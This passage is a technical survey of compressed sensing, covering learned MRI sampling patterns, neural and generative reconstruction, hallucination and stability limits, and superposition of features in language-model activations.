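Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) offers less freedom in the choice of measurements. The scanner records spatial frequencies of the image, each a weighted sum of all the pixels. The designer can choose which frequencies to record, but not the weights. Recording fewer frequencies shortens the scan.

Bahadir, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Learning-based Optimization of the Under-sampling Pattern in MRI*, introduced LOUPE, an early method that learns which frequencies to measure while training a reconstruction network. A longer paper, *Deep-learning-based Optimization of the Under-sampling Pattern in MRI* (Bahadir, Wang and colleagues, 2019), explains what training can exploit. The scanner need not record a frequency that has the same value in every scan, or one that can be predicted from others, because the decoder can fill it in. Readings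 are most useful for frequencies that vary a lot between scans and cannot be predicted from the rest.

Recording a frequency is a yes-or-no decision, and gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly. LOUPE solves this in four steps:

1. Each frequency has a trainable number, which an S-shaped function (a sigmoid) turns into a probability P between 0 and 1.
2. A rescaling step gives the probabilities the required average. For a scan eight times as fast, the average is 1/8.
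3. For each training image, the method draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for every frequency. A strict rule would record the frequency if U is at most P.
4. In place of the strict rule, LOUPE multiplies the frequency by a steep sigmoid of P − U, which is close to 1 when P is clearly larger and close to 0 when it is clearly smaller.

With the steepness of 200 used in the paper, P = 0.30 and U = 0.20 give a factor of almost exactly 1. If U is 0.29, the factor is 0.88, and a small change in P alters it noticeably. The gradient therefore comes mainly from cases where P is close to U. Because U is random, this sometimes happens for every frequency with a probability between 0 and 1.

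The learned patterns for knees concentrated on sideways frequencies, because tissue contrast in the knee is greater in that direction, and those for brains were spread more evenly around the centre. On knee scans from ten test subjects, the learned patterns gave better images than the standard ones with each of four reconstruction methods.

LOUPE uses one pattern for all scans. More recent methods adapt the pattern to each scan, so later readings depend on earlier ones. In *KELP*, Dhar, Gautam and Ravishankar (2025) first record a fixed set of low frequencies, which takes a third of the available readings. A network then scores the other candidates, and the scanner records those with the highest scores. Training uses a straight-through estimator for this choice, in which the forward calculation uses the actual yes-or-no pattern but the gradient is calculated as if that pattern were the network's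 smooth probabilities. The network also learns from good patterns that a slower search found for each training scan.

On knee scans at eight times the normal speed, with the better of two types of decoder, random patterns reached 25.4 dB, LOUPE 27.5 dB and the new method 28.7 dB. At four times the normal speed, the new method beat LOUPE by a similar margin, 1.1 dB. Alternating between training the pattern and training the decoder also helped. With the simpler decoder at eight times the normal speed, it gave 27.3 dB, compared with 25.6 dB when the decoder stayed fixed while the pattern was trained.

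*Frequency Error-Guided Under-sampling Optimization for Multi-Contrast MRI Reconstruction* (2026) describes jointly training patterns and decoders as a growing trend. It proposes using a second type of image of the same patient as a further source of structure to decide which frequencies to record.

### What happens to a rare feature

All these methods minimize an average over training samples. A feature that is almost never active contributes almost nothing to the average, even if the summary misses it every time.

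Suppose that a sample typically has ten active features, each with the value 1, and that one particular feature is active only once in 100,000 samples. If that feature's column in A is zero, the feature lies in the null space of A, and the decoder outputs 0 when the true value is 1. The squared error on that sample is 1, but the average over all samples is only 0.00001, which is one millionth of the signals' average squared length of 10.

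Suppose one more reading is available. It could make the rare feature recoverable or correct a common feature, active in one sample out of ten, that the decoder reports as 0.97 instead of 1. Correcting the common feature lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 0.03² = 0.00009, nine times the gain from recovering the rare feature, so minimizing the loss means using the reading for the common one. Giving the rare feature's errors more than nine times their normal weight would reverse the choice, but this requires knowing in advance that the feature exists and matters.

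The training data may not even contain the feature. With 20,000 samples, the number used for the radio channels, the chance of this is 82%. If the feature is absent, a zero column in the unrolled autoencoder has an advantage over a nonzero one, which can only add errors, because it keeps the estimate for that feature at zero, the correct value for every training sample. This fits the toy experiment, where only the entries that were sometimes active had large weights.

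A normal test would probably not reveal the problem either, because a test set of 2,000 samples has a 98% chance of not containing the feature. The test set would need about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of containing it at least once.

In a random matrix, by contrast, a rare feature's column is typically about as long as any other, because the matrix is drawn without regard to how often each feature occurs. The guarantees for random matrices rely on this independence from the data. Rekha and colleagues note that methods trained on data often lack well-established guarantees, because they optimize reconstruction without enforcing the mathematical properties that recovery requires. A learned matrix could still have those properties, but low average reconstruction error is not evidence that it does.

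A rare object is not necessarily a rare feature in this sense. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) reports that reconstruction networks performed well on small pathologies, and suggests this was because the anatomy, the scanner and the type of image stayed the same. A lesion may be unusual as a whole and still consist of frequencies that the scanner records. The test is whether the readings differ between an image with the lesion and one without it.

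### Tests on a different distribution

A matrix trained on one source of data may do worse on another. Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2025), in *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, tested this for MRI by training sampling patterns and decoders on one set of brain scans and evaluating them on a set from a different source. They sampled frequencies along parallel lines (Cartesian) and along lines through the centre (radial), and used two decoders, a convolutional network (U-Net) and a transformer. The table shows the learned patterns' improvement over the fixed ones in decibels.

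| Pattern and decoder | Original dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian, transformer | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cartesian, U-Net | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Radial, transformer | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Radial, U-Net | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The learned patterns stayed ahead in all four cases and kept most of their lead. Wattad and colleagues also trained versions with noise in the images or in the positions of the recorded frequencies. Fixed patterns beat the learned ones in two of these twelve comparisons, both Cartesian and both by less than 0.3 dB.

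This is good evidence that a learned pattern can work on a new scanner. But both datasets are of brains, and Wattad and colleagues leave other organs to future work. The differences between the LOUPE patterns for knees and brains suggest that switching organs would be harder than switching scanners. The results are also averages over 2,000 images, so failures on a few unusual images would barely change them.

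The decoder can overfit as well. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, a network trained on brain images for 60 passes through the data reconstructed brains better than it had after 15 passes, but its reconstruction of a knee was blurrier and had more artifacts. Someone who compared the two versions only on brains would have chosen the one that did worse on the knee.

### Adding random rows

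Training the matrix without data is one way to keep a guarantee. Rekha and colleagues do this with a loss based on mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two columns, but a matrix trained this way cannot exploit the structure of particular signals.

Indyk, Vakilian and Yuan (2019), in *Learning-Based Low-Rank Approximations*, combine learned and random rows in one matrix, S. Their task, which is related to compressed sensing, is to find the best rank-k approximation of a large table of numbers X, such as a video frame. A rank-k approximation is one whose rows are all combinations of only k rows. To save space, the algorithm first computes a "sketch" SX, which is small because S has few rows. It then finds the best rank-k approximation of X whose rows are combinations of the rows of SX.

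The next table shows the average error in excess of the best possible rank-10 approximation, for three kinds of data.

| Rows of S | Video | Hyperspectral images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random | 5.22 | 7.90 | 17.08 |
| 20 random | 2.09 | 2.92 | 7.99 |
| 10 learned and 10 random | 0.20 | 0.78 | 3.73 |
| 20 learned | 0.10 | 0.52 | 2.95 |

Replacing half of the learned rows by random ones increased the error, but the mixture was still far better than 20 random rows.

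Indyk and colleagues prove that, for every table X, the error with the mixed matrix is at most the error with its random rows alone. The larger sketch includes every row of the smaller one, so the algorithm can still choose any approximation available with the random rows, and it picks the best. The worst-case guarantee is the same as for the 10 random rows alone, so the other half of the 20 rows does not improve it.

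The proof depends on the algorithm, which uses the full table X a second time to pick the best approximation. Indyk and colleagues point out that adding rows can make the results much worse for another algorithm, which takes the main directions of the sketch without this comparison. *Learning the Positions in CountSketch* (2020) describes a simple alternative, running the algorithm separately with a learned and a random sketch and keeping the better result. A later version, *Learning the Positions in CountSketch* (2023), shows that for low-rank approximation the combined matrix is never worse than this and can be much better. Both approaches require measuring the error, which a reader who has only the summary cannot do.

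A similar guarantee holds for l1 minimization, without access to the full signal. A change to the signal that leaves all readings of the mixed matrix unchanged also leaves the random readings unchanged, so the null space of the mixed matrix lies inside that of its random part. If the random part has the null space property of order k, the mixed matrix has it too, and l1 minimization recovers every k-sparse signal from exact readings. The error bound for noisy readings also holds for the mixed matrix if ε also covers the errors in the learned readings.

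The random part must be large enough by itself. In the earlier example with 100 active features out of a million, it needs about 920 readings no matter how many learned ones there are. A single random row would almost certainly take the rare feature out of the null space, but the decoder could still attribute its effect to other features. The guarantee also holds only for l1 minimization or another decoder that has its own proof. A neural network trained on the same samples as the matrix might ignore the random readings whenever the learned ones are enough for typical signals.

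## Neural networks that reconstruct signals from few measurements

l1 minimization relies on a single assumption about the signal, that most of its entries are zero. A neural network trained on examples can rely on anything the examples have in common, such as the usual shape of a knee. This learned prior often reduces the number of readings needed. It also fills in whatever the readings leave open, and nothing in the result marks the filled-in parts.

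### Building a learned decoder

The simplest kind is a direct network, which takes the readings as input and outputs the signal. Lohit, Kulkarni and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-iterative Reconstruction of Compressively Sensed Images*, built one called ReconNet. They took 21,760 blocks of 33 × 33 pixels from 91 photographs, measured each block with a random matrix, and trained the network to reconstruct each block from its readings. One pass through the network is about a thousand times faster than older iterative methods, which can take five minutes for a 256 × 256 pixel image. ReconNet also produced better images than those methods when there were at most a tenth as many readings as pixels.

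A direct network works only for the matrix and the noise level used in training, as Metzler, Mousavi and Baraniuk (2017), in *Learned D-AMP*, point out. Their own decoder is an unrolled algorithm, like the one that Wu and colleagues used to train measurement matrices. It has ten stages, each with three steps:

1. Compute the readings that the current estimate would give and compare them with the actual readings.
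2. Change the estimate to reduce the difference.
3. Pass the result through a denoising network, which removes whatever does not look like part of a natural image.

The measurement matrix appears only in the first two steps, so the denoiser can in principle work with any matrix, but whether it does depends on the training. Metzler and colleagues trained one version as a whole, with a fifth as many readings as pixels, and another by training its denoisers separately to clean up noisy images. With the same number of readings as in training, the first version was slightly better, at 33.1 dB against 31.6. With a quarter as many readings, it fell to 18.7 dB, while the second reached 25.9. Some loss of quality is unavoidable with fewer readings, but the 7 dB gap between the two versions comes from the training.

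A third approach uses a generative model, a network that produces realistic signals. In the simplest case, a generator G turns a short list of numbers u into a signal G(u), and the decoder searches for the u that makes G(u) best fit the readings. Diffusion models, a more recent type, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. To reconstruct a signal, the decoder adjusts these steps so that the result also fits the readings.

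### A guarantee for generative models

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, prove a guarantee that does not mention sparsity. Let G be a network with q inputs and ℓ layers that uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values by zero. Let A be a random Gaussian matrix with at least a constant times q · ℓ · log n rows. The readings are y = Az + e, as before, and the decoder finds an input û whose fit to the readings is within τ of the best possible. Then, with high probability,

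‖G(û) − z‖₂ ≤ 6 · min ‖G(u) − z‖₂ + 3‖e‖₂ + 2τ,

where the minimum is over all inputs u. The number of inputs q plays the part that the number of nonzero entries k played for sparse signals. The first term on the right is six times the distance from the true signal to the nearest signal that the generator can produce. More readings do not reduce it.

The proof needs a condition similar to the restricted isometry property. Any two outputs of G must have readings at least, say, 0.8 times as far apart as the outputs. Suppose the search for û is perfect, so τ is zero.

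1. Let x be the output of G closest to z, at a distance ρ. A random matrix is very unlikely to more than double the length of z − x, so the readings of x differ from y by at most 2ρ + ‖e‖₂.
2. The decoder's answer fits y at least as well as x does. The readings of these two outputs are therefore at most 4ρ + 2‖e‖₂ apart.
3. By the condition, the outputs themselves are at most 5ρ + 2.5‖e‖₂ apart.
4. Adding the distance ρ between x and z gives 6ρ + 2.5‖e‖₂, which is within the bound.

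Step 1 holds only for a signal chosen before the matrix, so the bound is a fixed-signal guarantee for signals that the generator cannot produce. It is consistent with the proof by Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore that a uniform Euclidean guarantee needs a number of readings proportional to n. For signals that the generator can produce, ρ is zero and step 1 is unnecessary, so the bound is uniform.

Bora and colleagues prove a similar result for any generator whose output changes by at most L times as much as its input. Their result has an extra error term δ, and the number of readings grows with q · log(L/δ) if the inputs have bounded length. *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) shows that the extra term is unavoidable for such generators in general. It also constructs a network whose outputs are sparse signals, which makes ordinary sparse recovery a special case of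 recovery with a generator. According to *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Compressive Sensing with Generative Models* (2019), some generators require about q · log(L/δ) readings whatever the algorithm.

In the experiments, a generator with 20 inputs produced images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. With 25 readings, it did as well as Lasso did with 400. Lasso is a version of l1 minimization that tolerates noise. But the generator stopped improving after about 100 readings, and Lasso overtook it at somewhat more than 500. For photographs of faces, each with 12,288 numbers, Lasso overtook the generator at about 5,000 readings.

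To find out why, Bora and colleagues gave the decoder every pixel of a digit. The average error per pixel was still 0.005, compared with 0.009 from 100 readings. For images made by the generator itself, recovery was almost perfect with very few readings. Most of the error on real images therefore came from details that the generator could not produce. The theorem's usefulness depends on how good the generator is, and ρ is unknown for a new signal.

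### What the readings fix and what the prior supplies

For any matrix A, a signal splits into two perpendicular parts,

z = z_meas + z_null.

The measured part, z_meas, is the shortest signal that gives the same readings as z. The null part, z_null, lies in the null space, so it has no effect on the readings. Without noise, the readings determine z_meas completely, and only the prior can supply z_null.

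In the earlier example with three features and two readings, the French question (1,1,0) and the recipe (0,0,1) both give the readings (1,1). They have the same measured part, (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), but their null parts are (2/3, 2/3, −2/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 1/3), respectively. If a decoder reports a recipe when the text is a French question, its error is therefore entirely in the null part.

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, use this split to define hallucinations. They extend the null space to include directions that affect the readings only very weakly. If the matrix shrinks a direction by a factor of 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the readings becomes an error of 10 in the signal, so in practice the prior has to supply this direction too. They then define two "hallucination maps" of a reconstruction:

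- The measurement-space map is the difference between its measured part and the estimate computed directly from the readings.
- The null-space map is the difference between its null part and the null part of the true signal.

An ordinary error map, the difference between the reconstruction and the truth, combines hallucinations with errors from noise or a wrong model of the scanner. Bhadra and colleagues found cases where this map did not reveal a hallucination that mattered for a specific task.

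A reconstruction ẑ can be checked by comparing Aẑ with the actual readings. This can expose errors in the measured part but not in the null part, because A sends those to zero. In the example, the false recipe fits the readings exactly. Forcing the decoder to fit the readings more closely doesn't correct errors in the null part either, since it changes only the measured part. The null-space map would show the error, but computing it requires the true signal, which is available in a simulation and not in a clinic.

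Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, note that people often use "hallucination" more broadly, for errors of deep-learning devices in general, and propose a common definition. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) reserves the term for meaningful-looking content that the reconstruction method adds or amplifies without support from the measured signal, and excludes blur and missing texture. Some of this content is obviously wrong, but plausible details are harder to spot, and the paper identifies them by comparing the reconstruction with the ground truth.

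Images of good overall quality can still contain such errors. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, quote a clinical evaluation of a deep-learning method for faster MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, some of which could be mistaken for disease.

### Tests of instability

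A decoder can also react too strongly to tiny changes in the readings. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Antun and colleagues tested several medical imaging networks in three ways.

1. They searched for small perturbations that change the reconstruction as much as possible. Some perturbations that were almost invisible in the original image caused severe artifacts in the reconstruction.
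2. They added small details, such as letters and symbols, that the training images did not contain. Some reconstructions blurred or lost them, which suggests that a small tumour could disappear too.
3. They changed the number of readings without retraining. Some networks produced worse images when they received more readings.

The first test looks for the worst perturbation, so it does not measure how often ordinary scanner noise has this effect. The other two are closer to normal use, because patients differ from the training set and hospitals change their scanning protocols.

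Two later studies dispute that neural networks are especially fragile. In one, Genzel, Macdonald and März (*Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, 2020) searched for worst-case perturbations of both trained networks and total-variation minimization, a classical method that favours images with few edges. Standard networks were about as robust as the classical method. Adding random noise to the readings during training was important for this result, because a network trained only on noise-free readings can learn to rely on differences far smaller than any real noise.

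In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) compared neural networks with sparsity-based methods. Small worst-case perturbations harmed both, and a change of dataset reduced the quality of trained and untrained methods by similar amounts. Methods with better overall image quality also recovered small details better. Instability alone is therefore not a reason to prefer a classical decoder over a neural network.

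But training with noise addresses only sensitivity to small changes. Iagaru and colleagues prove that it does not protect against hallucinations, and that a decoder can even hallucinate because it is too stable. If two different signals have almost the same readings, a very stable decoder gives almost the same answer for both, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

### Accuracy against stability

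*The Troublesome Kernel*, a paper by Gottschling and colleagues in SIAM Review, traces both problems to the null space, or kernel. One of its arguments needs only the triangle inequality. Suppose two possible signals, z and z′, have readings at most ε apart, and a decoder reconstructs each signal with an error of at most η. The two reconstructions are then at least ‖z − z′‖₂ − 2η apart, so a change of at most ε in the readings can change the reconstruction by at least that much.

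For example, suppose the two signals are 1 apart, their readings are 0.01 apart, and the decoder reconstructs each signal with an error of 0.1. The reconstructions are then at least 0.8 apart, so the decoder magnifies the difference between the readings at least 80 times. If the scanner's noise can also be as large as 0.01, it can turn the readings of one signal into those of the other. The decoder will then add a detail that is absent or leave out one that is present. It can avoid this only by being less accurate on at least one of the signals.

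The argument applies to every decoder, trained or not. Compressed sensing avoids the problem by restricting the signals. When A has the restricted isometry property of order 2k with a small constant, two k-sparse signals that differ substantially also produce substantially different measurements. Realistic brain scans have no such guarantee, because two scans may differ only by a small cyst that changes the measurements by less than the noise.

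The paper also proves that a decoder that is too accurate on a single image can transfer details from it to another image. According to the paper, hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not rare, and standard training may encourage them. A training loss that rewards accuracy on both of two nearly indistinguishable images pushes the decoder towards the unstable solution. The best compromise between accuracy and stability is generally hard to find. The number of such pairs that a given scanner and group of patients will produce does not follow from these results and has to be measured.

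### One answer or several samples

When the readings fit several signals, a decoder that returns a single answer leaves out the others. Posterior sampling instead draws signals at random according to their probability given the readings. By Bayes' theorem, this probability is proportional to the signal's prior probability multiplied by the probability that the signal would produce those readings. Diffusion models are a common way to do this sampling approximately.

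If 75% of the texts with the earlier readings (1,1) are recipes and 25% are French questions, three kinds of decoder would respond as follows.

| Decoder | Answer | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable signal | (0,0,1), a recipe | 0.75 |
| Smallest average squared error | (0.25, 0.25, 0.75) | 0.56 |
| One posterior sample | a recipe with probability 75%, otherwise a French question | 1.13 |

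All of these answers fit the readings. The answer with the smallest mean squared error is an average that describes neither text, and in images such averages look blurred. Lohit and colleagues reduced the blur by training ReconNet against a second network, which was trained to distinguish ReconNet's images from real ones. A posterior sample always looks realistic, but its mean squared error is exactly twice that of the average.

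The advantage of sampling comes from repetition. With ten samples, there is a 94% chance that at least one will be a French question, which would show a reader that the readings allow more than one possibility. The three values also change together from sample to sample, showing which combinations remain possible. But if French questions made up only 1% of the texts with these readings, there would still be a 37% chance that 100 samples included none.

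Agreement between samples is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the training data contained no French questions, every sample could be a recipe, even though the readings also fit a French question. The samples measure uncertainty under the learned prior, which may be wrong. Iagaru and colleagues give a similar warning about methods that use variation between samples to detect hallucinations. When a generative model does not match the true distribution, a false detail can appear in every sample and look certain.

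### Bounding the size of hallucinations

Iagaru and colleagues' approach instead requires a set of possible signals but not their probabilities. For given readings and a given noise level, the feasible set contains every realistic signal that could have produced those readings. Its diameter, D_y, is the largest distance between two signals in it. Any answer is at least D_y/2 from one of those two signals, so no decoder can guarantee a smaller error.

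The diameter D_y is also an upper bound on the error of any decoder that always returns a realistic signal fitting the readings, because its answer belongs to the feasible set. This bound is useful only if the feasible set is small. Iagaru and colleagues also prove that, for some signals, such a decoder will hallucinate details of any size below D_y/2 unless it returns several answers that differ enough. Lowering this limit requires changing the problem, for example by taking better measurements.

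An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the effect of the feasible set. Iagaru and colleagues trained three networks to enlarge images of 12 × 12 pixels, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations on the first 100 test images and reconstructed even the missing digits accurately, because without noise each small image matched only one original in the dataset. The other two networks were trained with noise of size 0.3 and 0.6, while the closest small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. Both hallucinated, but the one trained with more noise did so more often and once turned a 4 into a 9.

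In practice, nobody has a complete list of realistic signals. A search through a dataset finds only some members of the feasible set, so it can underestimate the diameter but not overestimate it. For MRI, the search failed because even the closest pairs among more than 16,500 brain images had readings that differed by more than noise.

Iagaru and colleagues therefore constructed alternatives by hand. The method requires a known, linear measurement process:

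1. Choose a detail from another scan, such as a cyst.
2. Remove the part of the detail that affects the readings, which leaves only its null part.
3. Paste the rest into the image and smooth the edges.
4. Check whether the result still looks realistic and contains the detail. If so, the readings cannot tell whether the cyst is there.

They tried this with scans at eight times the normal speed and a standard reconstruction network. They added blood vessels to one image, removed some from another, and added a cyst to a third. All three images looked realistic, but the reconstructions showed none of the changes. However, part of a larger mass did affect the readings, and removing that part changed the mass's appearance so much that it was unclear whether the image was still realistic.

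To compare real errors with the lower bound, the researchers replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 suitable pairs of images. The network's larger error on each pair was usually above the bound, which is half the distance between the two images, but of the same order of magnitude. To reach the bound, the network would have had to output the average of the two images. The test covers one region of the brain and one network, and each feasible set contained only two images, so the true ambiguity may be larger.

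## Activations as compressed measurements of features

Engineers who compress images or radio channels want to recover the signal. Under the linear model h = Dz, a language model also compresses, because the d numbers in an activation are d measurements of the n feature values. The dictionary D is the measurement matrix, and d takes the place of r. D and its only decoder, the rest of the model, are trained together to predict text, not to recover z. We assume for now that an outsider knows D and sees the whole activation.

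### How training produces superposition

Elhage and colleagues drew the link to compressed sensing from networks small enough to inspect completely. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list of features to h = Dz and rebuilt it as

ẑ = ReLU(Dᵀh + b),

where b is a list of n adjustable constants, called biases. Training chose D and b to minimize the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

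The network stored more features than it had dimensions only when the features were sparse, as in the earlier case of five features in two dimensions. As sparsity increased, it first gave pairs of features opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features; with 20 features and five dimensions, it always kept the five most important, much as PCA would.

Sparsity matters because it leaves most inputs with at most one active feature. The readouts of the other features pick up their overlap with the active one. If an overlap is negative, the ReLU sets the readout to zero, so the overlap causes no error. A negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, but it lowers the readouts of active features too. The remaining errors come mainly from inputs with several active features, which are rare. Without the ReLU, every overlap causes errors even when only one feature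 is active, so storing extra features always adds at least as much error as it removes.

The earlier example of two features in one number, h = z₁ − z₂, shows the difference exactly. If each feature is active with probability p, the decoder ReLU(h) estimates the first feature with a mean squared error of p². That feature's variance is p(1 − p), so the decoder leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of the variance unexplained. This fraction approaches zero as the features become rarer.

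The best linear estimate of z₁ is p + h/2. For p = 0.01, this estimate is 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is. Both estimates are off by about a half. As p shrinks, these cases become rarer at the same rate as the feature itself, so half the variance of z₁ remains unexplained however small p is. This limit applies to estimating the value of z₁, but not to detecting whether the first feature is active. Checking whether h is above 0.5 detects the feature with exactly the same mistakes as the ReLU decoder.

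If two inputs produce the same activation h, no decoder can tell them apart. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, a ReLU decoder recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active. This happens even though the directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be.

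Training can nevertheless find dictionaries that allow recovery close to the compressed-sensing limit. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) trained a compression matrix together with a decoder that applies a linear map and keeps the k largest results. Recovery was nearly perfect when the width exceeded about k log(n/k). Two networks trained from different starting points stored the same features in different ways, so their raw activations looked less alike than their recovered features. However, this training explicitly rewarded reconstructing known features, unlike a language model's training.

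### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". Garg and colleagues show that linear representation and linear accessibility are separate claims. Linear representation means that the activation h equals Dz. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries gives each feature's value, to within an error ε, for every k-sparse list z.

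Let Dᵢ be the direction of feature i, and let wᵢ be the d weights of the probe that reads it. The probe's output is

wᵢ · h = zᵢ (wᵢ · Dᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ (wᵢ · Dⱼ) over all other features j.

The first product, wᵢ · Dᵢ, should be close to 1. The remaining sum is interference from other active features, and it should be close to zero.

This requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but those directions need not be perpendicular to each other. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1,0) and "happy" has the direction (1,1), which is 45 degrees away. The probe (1,−1) reads "cat" exactly, because its product with (1,0) is 1 and its product with (1,1) is 0. Likewise, the probe (0,1) reads "happy" exactly.

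Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all feature directions are almost parallel and each probe is almost perpendicular to its feature's direction, yet every probe works. If all probes and directions have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe must instead nearly match its feature's direction. In general, though, the weights that read a feature are not the vector one would add to the activation to increase it.

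### The width that each decoder needs

Garg and colleagues ask how large d must be for a suitable dictionary to exist. If the decoder can be nonlinear, the classical theorem on l1 minimization answers the question, and a width of order k log(n/k) is enough. For linear probes, they prove that a width of order k² log n is enough and that a width of order

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

is necessary. The dependence on the number of active features changes from linear to almost quadratic.

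The proof that k² log n dimensions are enough gives each feature a random direction of length 1. With high probability, any two directions then overlap by less than ε/k. Each feature's own direction serves as its probe. At most k active features interfere, each by less than ε/k, so the total error stays below ε.

The lower bound has to cover every choice of dictionary and probes:

1. Write the products wᵢ · Dⱼ into a table with n rows and n columns. The diagonal entries are close to 1. The rank of the table, which is the number of its linearly independent rows, is at most d, because every entry comes from vectors with d numbers.
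2. By a theorem of Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features therefore contains two features where the probe for one responds to the other by more than ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, shows that there must then be very many such pairs. Some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
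4. At least k of these responses have the same sign. If exactly those k features are active, the interference adds up to more than ε, and the probe reports a feature that is absent.

Garg and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for probes that only have to decide whether a feature is present. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe does not change the bound. This is consistent with the example of two features in one number, where the ReLU improved the estimate of the value but not the yes-or-no answer.

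In the earlier example with a million features and 100 active, the nonlinear formula gave about 920 readings. The linear lower bound, with its unknown constant also set to 1, gives 20,000 dimensions. A model with activations of 4,096 numbers falls between these two figures, which are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Also, the lower bound as stated, with an error of 0.5, applies only if there are at least 20 million features when 100 are active.

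A cruder calculation covers the example without any unknown constant. The rank of a table is at least the square of its diagonal sum, divided by the sum of all its squared entries. Suppose that every probe has an error below 0.5, and scale each row so that its diagonal entry is 1. The absolute values of any 100 off-diagonal entries in a row then add up to less than 1, which limits the sum of the squares of all the off-diagonal entries in that row to 100. With n equal to one million, the rank is therefore at least n²/(101n), or about 9,900. Linear probes therefore cannot read a million features this accurately in every combination of 100 from a model of width 4,096, however it is trained. The same calculation rules out more than 64 active features at this width.

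The number of features can grow exponentially with the width if k, the number active at once, is fixed, and this is true even with linear probes. But Elhage and colleagues point out that if every feature is active with the same probability, k grows in proportion to n, the total number of features. The number of features then grows only in proportion to the width. For example, with one feature in 10,000 active, the nonlinear formula gives about 920 dimensions for a million features and about 1,840 for two million.

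### Typical sets of active features

The quadratic bound comes from sets of features that all disturb the same probe in the same direction, but in most sets the disturbances mostly cancel. In a random dictionary, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1/64 at width 4,096. If 100 such overlaps have the same sign, they add up to about 1.6, and the probe is useless. If their signs are random, the sum is typically about 0.16. Keeping the same-sign sum small requires a width that grows with k², while a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor, is enough to keep the random-sign sum small.

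Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a theorem. Fix any set of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1, and then draw the directions at random. Without noise, the probability that any of the n linear readouts is wrong by ε or more is at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · log(2n/δ).

The order is k log n. This does not contradict Garg and colleagues, because they require one dictionary to work for every set, whereas Vompa's guarantee concerns one set at a time. Uniform and fixed-signal guarantees in compressed sensing differ in the same way.

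*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) keeps the dictionary fixed and makes the active features random. Each feature is 1 with a small probability and otherwise 0, and a ReLU readout has to identify exactly which ones are active. If the directions are spread evenly and overlap little, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to order d/log n active features. If it has to work for every set of active features, the limit is of order √d, even for the best-spread directions.

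The table compares the widths for a million features with 100 active. The last column allows an error of 0.5, except for l1 minimization, where recovery is exact.

| Decoder | Sets it must handle | Order of width | Constants set to 1 | More realistic constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 minimization | every set | k log(n/k) | 920 | about 1,840 |
| Linear | every set | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | 20,000 to 138,000 | at least 9,900 |
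| Linear | one set fixed in advance | k log n | 1,400 | at most 15,300 |

The figure of 15,300 is Vompa's bound with a failure probability of 1%. It is more than ten times what the order alone would give, mainly because of the factor 2/ε², which is 8 here. At width 4,096, the bound covers only 26 active features.

The results of Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a similar gap between asymptotic orders and guarantees. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with the largest overlap between any two directions as small as possible, their theorem for random sets of active features covers about 16 on average, again with a failure probability of 1%. Their result for every set covers 32, if such an arrangement exists. The guarantee for random sets is better only above a width of about 10,000.

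These guarantees require all million readouts to be right, but a reader can often accept some errors. With random directions, width 4,096 and 100 active features of value 1, the interference on each readout is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.16. Vompa's simulations support this approximation when failures are rare. A single probe that reports its feature whenever the score exceeds 0.5 gives a false alarm on about 0.07% of inputs. A reader who runs all million probes on one input will get nearly 700 false alarms along with the 100 true features.

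Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the false alarms to about four but misses about three of the active features. A higher threshold is better because inactive features vastly outnumber active ones. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives a related effect for layers that compute whether several features are active together. In very wide layers, placing the threshold halfway can reduce the number of features that the layer tolerates from n to the fourth root of n. But the gain in the example depends on all active features having the value 1, because a threshold of 0.7 would almost always miss a feature with the value 0.3.

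### Which case describes a network in use

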